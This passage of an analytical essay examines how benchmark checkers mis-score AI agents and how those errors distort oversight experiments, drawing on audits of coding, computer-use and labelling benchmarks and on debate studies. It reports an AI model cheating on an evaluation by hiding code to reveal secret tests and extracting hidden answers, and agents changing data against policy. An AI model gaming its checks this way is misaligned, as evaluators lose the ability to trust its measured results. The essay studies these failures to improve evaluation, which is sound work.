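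Some benchmarks have much lower rates of false passes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts bugs into correct programs and asks models to repair them. LeetCode, a programming site that runs its own hidden tests, rejected four (1.85%) of 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience found no wrong patches in a separate random sample of 100 that had passed, which is compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to about 4%.

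The paper's explanation for the low rate is that a model repairing a nearly correct program has fewer ways to go wrong than one writing a program from scratch. It cites a false-pass rate of 6.5% for programs written from scratch, on problems from the same source. The four rejected patches also involved more unnecessary rewriting, on average, than the accepted ones, though four patches are too few to rely on. If this explanation is right, the low rate is due as much to the task as to the quality of the tests.

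### One checker, several error rates

The first premise, that checkers are wrong often enough to matter, holds for most of the checkers in these audits but fails for at least one. A checker's error rate depends on the tasks and the agents tested, and it can change a good deal when only the agent changes.

OSWorld's scripts provide the clearest case. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an AI verifier that decides whether a computer-use agent has finished its task. They ran two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and compared the verifier with the benchmark's scripts and with human evaluation. They report that the scripts produce false fails but don't say how many. Their figures for how the verifier performed against the scripts and against human evaluation allow a rough estimate.

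Around 22% of the scripts' fail verdicts on the stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were false. The scripts passed the agent on about 202 tasks and failed it on about 159. The verifier accepted 94.4% of the passes, or about 191, which were 79.2% of everything it accepted, so it accepted about 241 episodes. The human evaluators agreed with 94.0% of these acceptances, or about 226, which were 95.2% of all the successes they recognised, so they recognised about 238. The same calculation with the study's seven rival verifiers gives 236 or 237, so the scripts missed roughly 35 successes. The true share of false fails would be higher if the scripts also passed some failures, because the totals show only the difference between the two kinds of error.

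For the weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the scripts recorded about 81 passes and 280 fails. The same calculation gives 102 to 111 human-recognised successes, depending on the verifier, so the published figures can't be fully consistent with one another. They still imply that only 8% to 11% of the fails were false, probably because most of a weak agent's failures are real, while a strong agent more often reaches a correct result by a route the script doesn't recognise.

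Agents also differ in how often they benefit from lax tests. Before Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the two highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified were 1.4 points apart. The new tests rejected about 21% of the leader's previously passing patches and 16% of the runner-up's, and the runner-up moved into first place.

An experimenter therefore can't correct a new result using a checker's error rate from an earlier audit. For example, applying the 22% measured for the OSWorld scripts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to UI-TARS would predict about 62 false fails among UI-TARS's 280 failures, but the human verdicts imply a surplus of only 21 to 30.

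## Whether checker errors gather on hard, ambiguous or unusual episodes

The second premise is a *concentration of errors*, meaning that checkers are wrong more often on hard, ambiguous or unusual episodes than on the whole set. If wrong verdicts were instead scattered at random, an experimenter could allow for them with a single number. Testing the premise requires two error rates, one for such episodes and one for the rest, and most audits measure only the first.

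### Hard, ambiguous and unusual

A task is *hard* for an agent if the agent seldom completes it, so the same task may be easy for a stronger agent. Checkers could make more errors on hard tasks because these tend to have many requirements, and a checker that passes only work meeting all of them can go wrong on each one. If a checker makes ten independent checks, and each wrongly rejects good work 2% of the time, the checker will reject about 18% of fully correct episodes.

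*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures in search agents, used a model grader that agreed with human reviewers on about 92% of 872 individual criteria. But a case passes only if it meets every criterion, and the grader agreed with reviewers on 82.5% of the 200 whole cases.

A task is *ambiguous* if its instructions have more than one defensible reading. The checker usually encodes one of them, so an agent that chose another gets a false fail. Ambiguity is mostly a property of the task, because every agent that attempts it gets the same unclear instruction. (A simulated customer who muddles a request can also make a single episode ambiguous.)

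An episode is *unusual* if the agent took a route that the checker's author didn't foresee. Nobody can detect this by reading the task beforehand, because it depends only on what happens in the episode. An unforeseen but valid solution leads to a false fail, and an unforeseen shortcut leads to a false pass.

Checker errors are easier to find and fix when they affect a whole task than when they affect single episodes. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether models can write checkers for 222 agent tasks. Some of the checkers rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, and the wrong rejections were concentrated on those tasks. An experimenter can find this fault by reviewing one good episode, and a single repair corrects the verdicts on the task's other episodes. Experimenters have to find errors caused by unusual routes one episode at a time.

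### What repeated failure selects

Benchmark builders often collect hard tasks by keeping the ones that current models fail. But models are also marked as failing when the answer key is wrong, so this method collects badly scored tasks along with hard ones.

Suppose a benchmark has *N* cases and the label is wrong in a share π of them. The builder keeps only the cases that every model fails, which is a share *f* of the total. Let *c* be the share of all the wrongly labelled cases that the builder keeps. Then the kept set has *fN* cases, of which *cπN* have wrong labels, so the error rate in the kept set is

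$$\theta = \frac{c\,\pi N}{fN} = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

The formula holds whatever the reason models fail. Errors are concentrated in the kept set whenever *c* is larger than *f*, that is, whenever a wrongly labelled case is more likely than the average case to be one that every model fails.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured these quantities on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, which people have relabelled twice since its release. In the relabelling that Guo mainly relies on, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo then ran 66 image classifiers and found 1,892 photographs (3.8% of the set) that all of them got wrong, and 61% of these had a wrong label.

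With these figures, the formula gives *c* = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 0.21. The table also includes a milder selection, which keeps the images that one particular classifier gets wrong.

| Images kept | Share of all images (*f*) | Wrong labels among them (θ) | Share of all wrong labels (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| One classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
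| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

None of the 66 classifiers matched the label on about 21% of wrongly labelled images, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels are therefore much more common among images that no classifier matched, but about four fifths of them are on images where at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label. Someone who re-checked only the images that no classifier matched would find errors quickly but miss most of them.

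Only 11% of the universal failures were hard images in the intended sense, meaning correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there. Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could have named a different one.

The formula also suggests that as models improve, wrongly labelled cases make up a growing share of their remaining failures, because models stop failing correctly labelled cases faster. The OSWorld scripts seem to follow this pattern, since a larger share of their fail verdicts were false for the stronger agent.

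### Selections that did not collect errors

Label errors are not measurably more common in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier got wrong, than in ImageNet. One annotator labelled 200 ImageNet-A images for Guo without seeing any model's output, and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 they could decide (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% in ImageNet. The error rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images have wrong labels.

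ImageNet-A's builders had people pick out clear photographs of single objects from the images that the classifier failed, which probably explains much of this. Guo applied a version of the selection by classifier failure, without the human review, to ImageNet's own images from the same 200 classes. The share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%, so failure did select for errors even without human review. The rise was much smaller than the 60.4% predicted from Guo's other results, because the classifier chose among 200 classes instead of 1,000. This made the selection stricter but no better at picking out wrong labels.

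The result is stronger for AdVQA, a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models. Guo counted an answer as disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators had given it. By that measure, 10.5% of AdVQA's answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in the general set VQA v2. AdVQA's builders had also removed questions that annotators judged invalid, and Guo offered this as an explanation after the fact. In both cases, human review of the selected items seems to have undone the concentration of doubtful answers.

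The concentration can also be small when the selection is mild. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in Korean, sorted 5,808 wrong answers on three existing benchmarks by cause and attributed 342 of them, about 6%, to defective questions. Each of the 5,808 was a single model's wrong answer, and other models may have got some of the same questions right, so this selection is closer to the table's middle row than to its last.

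### Flagged and unflagged labels

A related method uses an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, which people then check. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied this method to ten datasets, flagging labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item that the researchers sent them. The workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong on average, with 2,916 of 5,440 confirmed wrong on ImageNet.

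The researchers treated the unflagged labels as correct without checking them, so their figure of 5.8% wrong labels on ImageNet is a minimum. The full relabelling that Guo used gives nearly twice as many, though the comparison is rough because the two definitions of a wrong label differ. An audit of this kind measures θ and *f* but not π, so it can show that errors are common among the suspicious cases but not how much more common they are there than elsewhere.

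Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, because they had learned the systematic mistakes in the labelling. A search limited to failures can therefore miss wrong labels that a model reproduces.

Image labels are only indirect evidence about agent checkers. A photograph's label is fixed before any classifier is run on it, whereas a checker's verdict depends on what the agent did, so the same test can be right about one episode and wrong about the next. Agents also genuinely fail many long tasks, which increases *f* and makes checker errors a smaller share of the recorded failures. Searching only those failures also can't find episodes that the checker wrongly passed.

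### Coding tasks that agents rarely solve

The best-known audit of difficult agent tasks has the same limitation as the flagged labels. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. OpenAI reports material faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

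Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed when the tests tried to import that function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the description covered. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy. The problem description covered only one of them, and models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

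The faulty problems amount to about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark, not counting any among the other 362. If those 362 were faulty at the same rate, about 215 of them would have faults, and faults would not be concentrated in the harder problems. That seems unlikely because o3 solved the 362 consistently, but its success only shows that the tests accept the fix it tends to write. The tests might still reject another correct fix, and OpenAI didn't report an equivalent review of these easier problems.

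GPT-5.2's results in the audit also resemble those of the classifiers that had learned ImageNet's wrong labels. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that has memorized the expected solution can pass a broken task and make the task look sound.

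OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was selective too. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and agents' attempts and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Engineers and AI investigators reviewed only those, so the estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken doesn't include any broken tasks there may be among the 445 that weren't flagged.

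### A comparison with the easier tasks included

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the premise directly in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, because they audited tasks at every level of difficulty. They studied SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. They measured difficulty by giving a small model eight attempts at each task.

Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each test of the fix with the bug report, without access to the small model's pass rate. When either flagged a test that might reject a correct fix, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the report but differed in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. The task counted as flawed if the tests rejected a fix that the judging model rated reasonable and the researchers could not repair the task by adding the missing requirement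 to the report.

In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the small model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those that it sometimes solved. The sample left out tasks that it always solved. The difference survives several changes of method:

| How the flaws are counted | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 74% | 20% |
| Including tasks that the researchers later repaired | 83% | 28% |
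| Only flaws that both models confirmed | 68% | 13% |
| Tasks with one test of the fix | 62% | 12% |
| Tasks with two or three such tests | 78% | 24% |
| Tasks with four or more | 83% | 32% |
| Labels from human annotators in a separate study | 61% | 21% |

The last row uses a larger pool of tasks and a broader definition of a flaw, but it matters because it doesn't depend on the two models. Two of the researchers also checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed with the models on all eight flagged tests from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. So if anything, the main result understates the difference.

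A failure on a flawed task can still be a correct verdict, and Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how many are wrong. On 29 flawed tasks, they could switch off every suspect check and run the remaining tests on fixes that had failed. About 31% passed, with similar shares for tasks that were never solved (115 of 349) and tasks that were sometimes solved (153 of 515).

Combining these shares with the main result suggests that roughly a quarter of the fail verdicts on episodes from never-solved tasks are false, compared with somewhat more than 6% on sometimes-solved tasks. Neither figure is precise, because the first comes from just nine tasks and a fix that passes the remaining tests may still be wrong. But the gap is large enough that false fails are probably more common on never-solved tasks.

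The result is partly circular, because the tests that define a task as hard are the same tests whose verdicts are in doubt. A test that rejects nearly every correct fix will make any task look unsolvable. When the researchers added a missing requirement to the bug report, the small model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, and adding one sentence raised one task from zero successes to seven. Successes did not rise on unchanged tasks that they measured again. Many of these tasks were hard only because the agent had to guess something that the report left out, so ambiguity explains much of the apparent effect of difficulty.

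This circularity limits what the result shows about difficulty itself, but an experimenter who chooses tasks by their low pass rate will still end up with the flawed tests. Finding out whether harder tasks have more flawed tests would take a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the checker, such as the time a skilled person needs. The number of tests is a partial substitute. Among sometimes-solved tasks, the share with flaws rises from 12% with one test to 32% with four or more, as one would expect if each additional requirement gives the checker another chance to go wrong.

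False passes showed no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that had passed on a set of audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. By this strict rule, 26.1% were wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty.

False passes are probably more common per attempt on easy tasks, because there are more passes. If the agent passes a task once in eight attempts, false passes make up under 5% of attempts even when 36% of passes are wrong. On a task that it always passes, 19% of attempts are false passes if 19% of passes are wrong. The second premise therefore holds for false fails on these coding tasks but not for false passes, and an auditor who looked only at hard tasks would miss many false passes.

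Other evidence also gives reason not to treat an agent's success as a sign that the task is sound. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared an automatic auditor that read agents' transcripts with one that saw only the task. On most of the benchmarks compared, the auditor that read transcripts issued at least as many of the most severe warnings about tasks the agent had passed as the other auditor did. If the transcripts had merely led it to blame the task whenever the agent failed, its additional warnings should have been about failed tasks.

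A demanding benchmark can also have an accurate checker, if its builder's figures are right. ProPakistani (2026) reports an audit by Datacurve, which built the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSWE gives agents shorter instructions than SWE-bench Pro and expects more code. Datacurve had a language model judge attempts at 30 random tasks from each benchmark. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The best model solved 70% of DeepSWE's tasks, according to VentureBeat, so the low error rates don't come from tasks that every model passes. But Datacurve has an interest in this result, and the error rates depend on the accuracy of the model that judged the attempts.

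### Episodes on which people disagree

Ambiguity is easier to study when several people have judged the same episode, because disagreement among them is a sign of it. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses a model judge to decide whether agents stay within their permissions. To check the judge, the paper compared its verdicts with those of five human annotators on 100 episodes. The annotators were unanimous on 68 episodes, and the judge disagreed with them on one of those.

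On the other 32 episodes, the judge reported at least eight violations that a majority of the annotators did not see. Its error rate was therefore at least 25% on these contested episodes and about 1.5% on the rest. This is the clearest concentration of errors at the level of single episodes, although "error" is too strong a word for some of these cases. In each of the eight, one or two annotators had also seen a violation, so a different panel of five might have agreed with the judge.

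Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, offers weaker evidence for a checker that compares database states. Two people judged 120 episodes from τ²-Bench on three separate questions. The more the two annotators disagreed on a question, the less the benchmark's verdict matched their final answer:

| Question | Agreement between annotators (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Benchmark's verdict matches final label |
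|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 0.69 | 82% |
| Was it right to change the data, or to leave it alone? | 0.48 | 76% |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? | 0.31 | 65% |

Three questions are weak evidence of a trend, and there is another explanation for the last row. The checker was built to judge the final result, so it may miss a policy breach that leaves the database as expected. A better test would compare the checker's error rate on the 62 episodes where the annotators disagreed about something with its rate on the other 58. Im has released the original labels and the episodes, so anyone could run this test.

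Evidence on episode length is even scarcer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives error rates by benchmark, but benchmarks differ in much more than length, so these rates don't isolate the effect of length. According to the paper, tasks have grown from about 30 actions in OSWorld to a median of 1.6 hours of human work in OSWorld 2.0, but the 150 episodes it audited all come from the older generation. The effect of length on checkers has to be inferred from the number of tests and criteria, as with SWE-Gym and the search grader.

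### Unusual routes and gamed checkers

Some of the false fails in the computer-use audit came from valid solutions that OSWorld's scripts did not recognise. These cases fit the idea that unusual routes cause errors, but they don't show whether errors are more common on unusual routes than on usual ones. To find out, somebody would have to sort all the episodes into usual and unusual, including those the checker scored correctly, and compare the error rates.

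In 11 of Im's 120 episodes, the agent changed a customer's data when it should have left them alone, for instance by cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. A model judge that read the transcripts passed all 11. It also passed about 92% of all the episodes that the annotators considered failures, so it was hardly worse on these than on other failures, and the 11 cases are little evidence that its errors gather on this unusual and harmful kind of episode. The benchmark's own checker correctly failed all 11.

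An agent that deliberately games its checker, however, looks for the places where the checker is weak. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had previously tested with the same setup.

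METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
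|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle row still gives evidence that the cheating was concentrated in certain tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, because the model had cheated in every usable attempt at them. The estimate of how long a task the model can manage depends heavily on those few tasks, so a small group of episodes can move it from about a day and a half of human working time to more than a month.

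METR's post doesn't give a measured error rate for unusual episodes, since it doesn't report how many attempts involved cheating or how many the automatic scoring alone would have passed. It also covers only the cheating that METR detected, so an exploit that nobody noticed would be recorded as an ordinary pass.

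## Which episodes test an overseer

According to the third premise, the episodes that checkers get wrong are the ones that test an overseer. Many episodes hardly test an overseer. If the agent usually succeeds, an overseer can score well by judging the few episodes it understands and accepting the rest.

Suppose an overseer answers two-choice questions with a model's help. It knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and copies the model on the rest, where the model is right a share *m* of the time. The overseer's accuracy is

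$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

With *k* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.75, this comes to 85%. The overseer alone would score 70% by guessing whenever it didn't know, and the model alone would score 75% if it were equally accurate on all the questions. The combination beats both by at least ten points, even though the overseer catches only errors it could have caught unaided. If the questions are harder and the overseer knows only 5% of the answers, the combination scores about 76%, only about one point more than the model alone.

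### Deference in sandwiching experiments

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected that this strategy had contributed to the gains Bowman and colleagues reported, and reanalysed the conversations behind 399 assisted MMLU answers. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. One might expect the opposite if participants had gained mainly by cross-examining the model. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

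These counts don't prove that participants deferred, because a hard question leads to more messages and more mistakes whatever strategy participants use. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference may explain some of the gain. Deference also doesn't explain the similar gain on QuALITY well, where the time limit meant participants could rarely have known the answer themselves.

For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants would rarely be able to answer alone, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language). In a preliminary experiment, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while participants who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for each answer, a format called a one-turn debate, scored 73%,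 not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the answers were mostly but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research questions from GPT-4, intended to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the control group 74%, so the guidance made no significant difference overall. (In the first of two waves of participants, the guided group did significantly worse.)

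Domain experts had verified the answers, so a faulty checker can't explain this null result. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%, so participants slightly lowered their average score by departing from it. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took that as support for it.

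Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, and say we can learn little from their results about scalable oversight in general. But they make a good case for comparing any method with plain consultation, where the model chooses an answer and argues for it without opposition. GPT-4 answered only 12 of the 48 questions incorrectly, so a participant's ability to catch errors affected just a quarter of the score.

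### Where two overseers differ

When an experiment compares two overseers, or one overseer with and without help, an *informative episode* is one on which they give different verdicts. On a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is then right. If overseer A alone is right on *a* episodes and overseer B alone is right on *b*, then over *n* episodes

$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = \frac{a-b}{n}$$

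Suppose overseers A and B disagree on 12 of 100 episodes, and A is right on nine of them. A's accuracy is then six points higher than B's. The labels on the other 88 episodes affect both overseers' measured accuracy equally, so they don't change the difference. For a comparison, the third premise therefore matters only if the checker is wrong about episodes on which the overseers disagree.

An episode can be informative for one comparison and useless for another. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first agreed or disagreed with the answer, and then the proposer and critic argued about it. In the consultancy condition, only the proposer argued.

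Claude Opus 4.5 judged 119 puzzles. Showing it the proposer's one-sided defence as well as the answer changed 42 verdicts, and adding a full exchange of arguments to the critic's opening changed seven. The puzzles where the verdict changed are the informative ones, so the same set provided six times as many informative cases for the first comparison as for the second. An experimenter can't tell from the puzzles alone which verdicts will change.

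Checker errors could well be common on informative episodes, because an ambiguous instruction that misleads a checker can also make two overseers disagree. But overseers also disagree when one of them misses something. None of the studies discussed here measures a checker's error rate separately on informative and uninformative episodes, so none directly tests whether errors are common on the informative ones.

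### A credulous judge or a faulty test

Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, most of the benefit over consultancy came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers. Such endorsements fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. A "wrong" answer is one that fails the benchmark's check, so the count includes any correct answers that the check wrongly failed and the judge accepted.

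The same research group has explained one result in both ways. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment on coding tasks derived from BigCodeBench. The judge endorsed 30% of the solutions that failed the tests when it saw only the proposed solutions, and 90% when it also read a debate. They concluded that judges are too credulous and that debate gives them more plausible arguments to believe. In the May paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute the same figures to noise in the specifications and tests.

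The table of judge verdicts against test results would look the same whether the debates misled the judge or helped it. The debates misled the judge if the solutions the tests rejected were wrong, but if many of those solutions were right, the debates helped it recognise good work and the tests recorded the improvement as a failure.

The May paper has clear examples of good solutions that the tests rejected. One task requires a series covering a range of dates, explicitly including both end dates. A series from 1 to 10 January should therefore have ten days, but the test requires nine. Both models in the debate wrote solutions that returned ten, and the judge endorsed them, but the tests failed them. Another test requires three output files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows.

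But examples don't show how much of the 90% came from faulty tests, and neither account reports expert verdicts on the endorsed solutions. The accounts also differ on the tasks, since the February post reports the result for a cleaned version of BigCodeBench and the May paper reports it for the original. Cleaning may not have made much difference, though. Of the 1,140 tasks, the first round found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications, whereas a later automated review flagged 646.

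For their main experiments in May, Elasky and colleagues switched to benchmarks they considered more reliable: CodeContests+, a set of programming problems with improved tests, and ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require an exact grid as the answer. They also had Claude Opus review some transcripts to find out why judges erred. This review could not reliably distinguish errors made by credulous judges from those caused by faulty tests, because Claude's instructions depended on whether the benchmark had already classed the judge's verdict as right or wrong.

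For a wrong endorsement, Claude was asked, among other things, whether the judge had constructed an explanation for its incorrect verdict. If the checker had wrongly failed a good solution, a judge with sound reasons for accepting it could therefore be labelled as rationalising a mistake. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked a sample of Claude's labels. False fails are less likely in the two puzzle pairings, where the answer is an exact grid, and debate helped in both.

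### Hard to judge, with a clear outcome

The main objection to the third premise is that an episode can be hard for an overseer and still have an outcome that nobody would dispute. One of the programming problems in the debate study asks for a tree (a branching structure of connected points) with a given number of points and a given total of subtree sizes. The smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a total below five. The proposed program ruled out only totals below *n*, so it treated a total of four as possible for three points.

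The judge accepted this program when it saw only the code. After the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge worked through a small case and rejected the program. The problem is informative for this comparison because the two verdicts differ, yet a short proof shows which one is right. The program also failed the tests, so an experimenter who relied on them would have scored both verdicts correctly.

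Experimenters can look for such cases deliberately. Some of the researchers behind the deference experiments also assembled a collection of long solutions in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked its errors. There, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, report how many items the experts considered reliable, meaning unambiguous and ready to use:

| Subject of the dataset | Items | Marked reliable |
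|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 319 | 222 (70%) |
| Science | 396 | 382 (96%) |
| Mathematics | 190 | 190 (100%) |
| Programming | 1,296 | 1,266 (98%) |
| Law | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Lojban | 192 | 120 (63%) |
| Surgery | 220 | 212 (96%) |

The best model tested was far from perfect at telling correct solutions to the science questions from flawed ones, yet experts set aside only 14 of 396 items. So items can be hard without being ambiguous, at least when they are written solutions. A much larger share of the adversarially selected medical questions proved unreliable. That fits the earlier evidence that selecting for failure collects faulty items, though the Lojban set lost an even larger share.

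For agents' work, *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) provides cases whose outcome depends on a small change in the instruction. Annotators wrote pairs of similar requests and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Swapping the recordings within a pair produces episodes that look finished but answer the wrong request. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent. The recording shows 115 steps of competent work in two design programs, but the finished logo has a pentagon instead.

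An overseer gains nothing by deferring on these cases. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, one model judged 98.9% of the matched recordings successful and the same share of the swapped ones. Accepting everything scores 50% on their main measure, which averages accuracy on the successes and on the failures. On the harder of two evaluation sets, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the recording, scored 80.9%, rejecting 90.0% of the failures but accepting only 71.8% of the successes.

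The construction produces clear failures more easily than clear successes. A review by the annotation company kept all 850 swapped recordings as genuine failures. Of the 850 recordings paired with their own instruction, Lù and colleagues dropped 327 (38%) because reviewers raised concerns that nobody could resolve. Those recordings showed people carrying out requests that the annotators had written themselves, so even a deliberate success is often hard to confirm.

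Some doubtful labels may remain. In one recording, the task was to put a copy of a code repository in a specified folder, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the work because it believed the copy was in a different folder. The label counts the recording as a success, and GPT-5.5 agreed. If Opus was right about the location, a strict reviewer could reasonably reject the work too. The episode helps compare the two judges, but its outcome looks open to dispute.

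Lù and colleagues also chose the harder set partly by how often models failed on each recording. Three other models each judged every recording eight times, and a recording went into the harder set if no more than 18 of the 24 verdicts matched its label. A wrong label would make a recording look hard. But the harder set contains 44% of the evaluation recordings, so wrong labels can be at most about 2.3 times as common in it as among all the evaluation recordings. The overall rate of wrong labels is unknown, because Lù and colleagues didn't measure agreement between independent annotators.

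Constructed cases are also less realistic. AgentHorizon contains only near misses, not the loops, crashes and gradual drift of real agent failures. Its recordings come from people and include no agent explaining or defending its work. This omission could matter, because a one-sided defence changed over a third of Opus 4.5's verdicts on the puzzles. Many of the errors in FindTheFlaws are artificial too, and may differ from those a deceptive model would make. Doing well on constructed cases shows that an overseer can find a planted discrepancy, which is necessary for overseeing real agents but may not be enough.

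The third premise is therefore too broad. Ambiguous episodes probably do both divide overseers and mislead checkers, but an episode that is hard to judge without being ambiguous can have a reliable label. If most of an experiment's informative episodes are hard but unambiguous, a checker may score them accurately.

### Asking for the error as well as the verdict

A verdict can be right for the wrong reason. In a pilot debate on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a solution without verifying its key step, and the benchmark scored the approval as correct because the final number was correct. They left mathematics out of the May experiments because of such cases. However, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, later reported improvements in mathematics as well.

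Asking the overseer to identify the error is a stricter test than asking only for a verdict, because an overseer who rejects work on a vague suspicion gets no credit. On the science questions in FindTheFlaws, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. In an experiment that recorded only verdicts, the three models would have looked about equally good as overseers.

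The hardest test in the collection uses arguments about whether computer programs work. In each argument, the conclusion is correct but the reasoning is faulty. The best model identified the fault in 40% of the arguments, compared with a human expert baseline of 26%. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts' low agreement may mean that some of the arguments have no single correct diagnosis.

Stricter scoring therefore needs better labels. On the science questions, o3 identified the same first error as the solutions' authors only 78.5% of the time, even when given the correct solution. Another language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and that automatic checker can also be wrong.

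AgentHorizon uses a coarser version, in which a judge must assign each failure to one of three categories: the main goal wasn't achieved, the work had a harmful side effect, or the request was misunderstood. Judges were worst at identifying side effects, such as an unrequested message posted to an all-staff channel. An experimenter could ask for something more specific about an agent's episode, such as the step where the pentagon appeared or an input on which the program fails. Others can check such a claim without relying on the benchmark's verdict.

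Requiring an overseer to name the error helps only with rejections. If an overseer accepts an episode that the tests failed, it has no error to name, so we can't tell whether it recognised good work that the tests wrongly failed or missed a real fault.

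## How wrong verdicts change a measured oversight result

If a checker's mistakes are unrelated to an overseer's, they pull every score towards 50% and make overseers look more alike than they are. Related mistakes do more harm, because an overseer gets credit for making the same mistakes as the checker, and the worse of two overseers can then score higher.

### Errors unrelated to the overseer's

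Let *a* be the share of episodes that an overseer judges correctly and *e* the share on which the checker is wrong. A verdict can only be pass or fail, so the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the checker is equally likely to err whether or not the overseer is right, the overseer's measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If a fraction *e* of the checker's verdicts are wrong, and these errors are independent of the overseer's mistakes, a perfect overseer scores only 1 − *e*, while one who flips a coin still scores 50%. The measured gap between any two overseers is 1 − 2*e* times the true gap.

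| Checker's error rate | Score of a perfect overseer | Score of an 80% accurate overseer | A true gap of 10 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 78.8% | 9.6 points |
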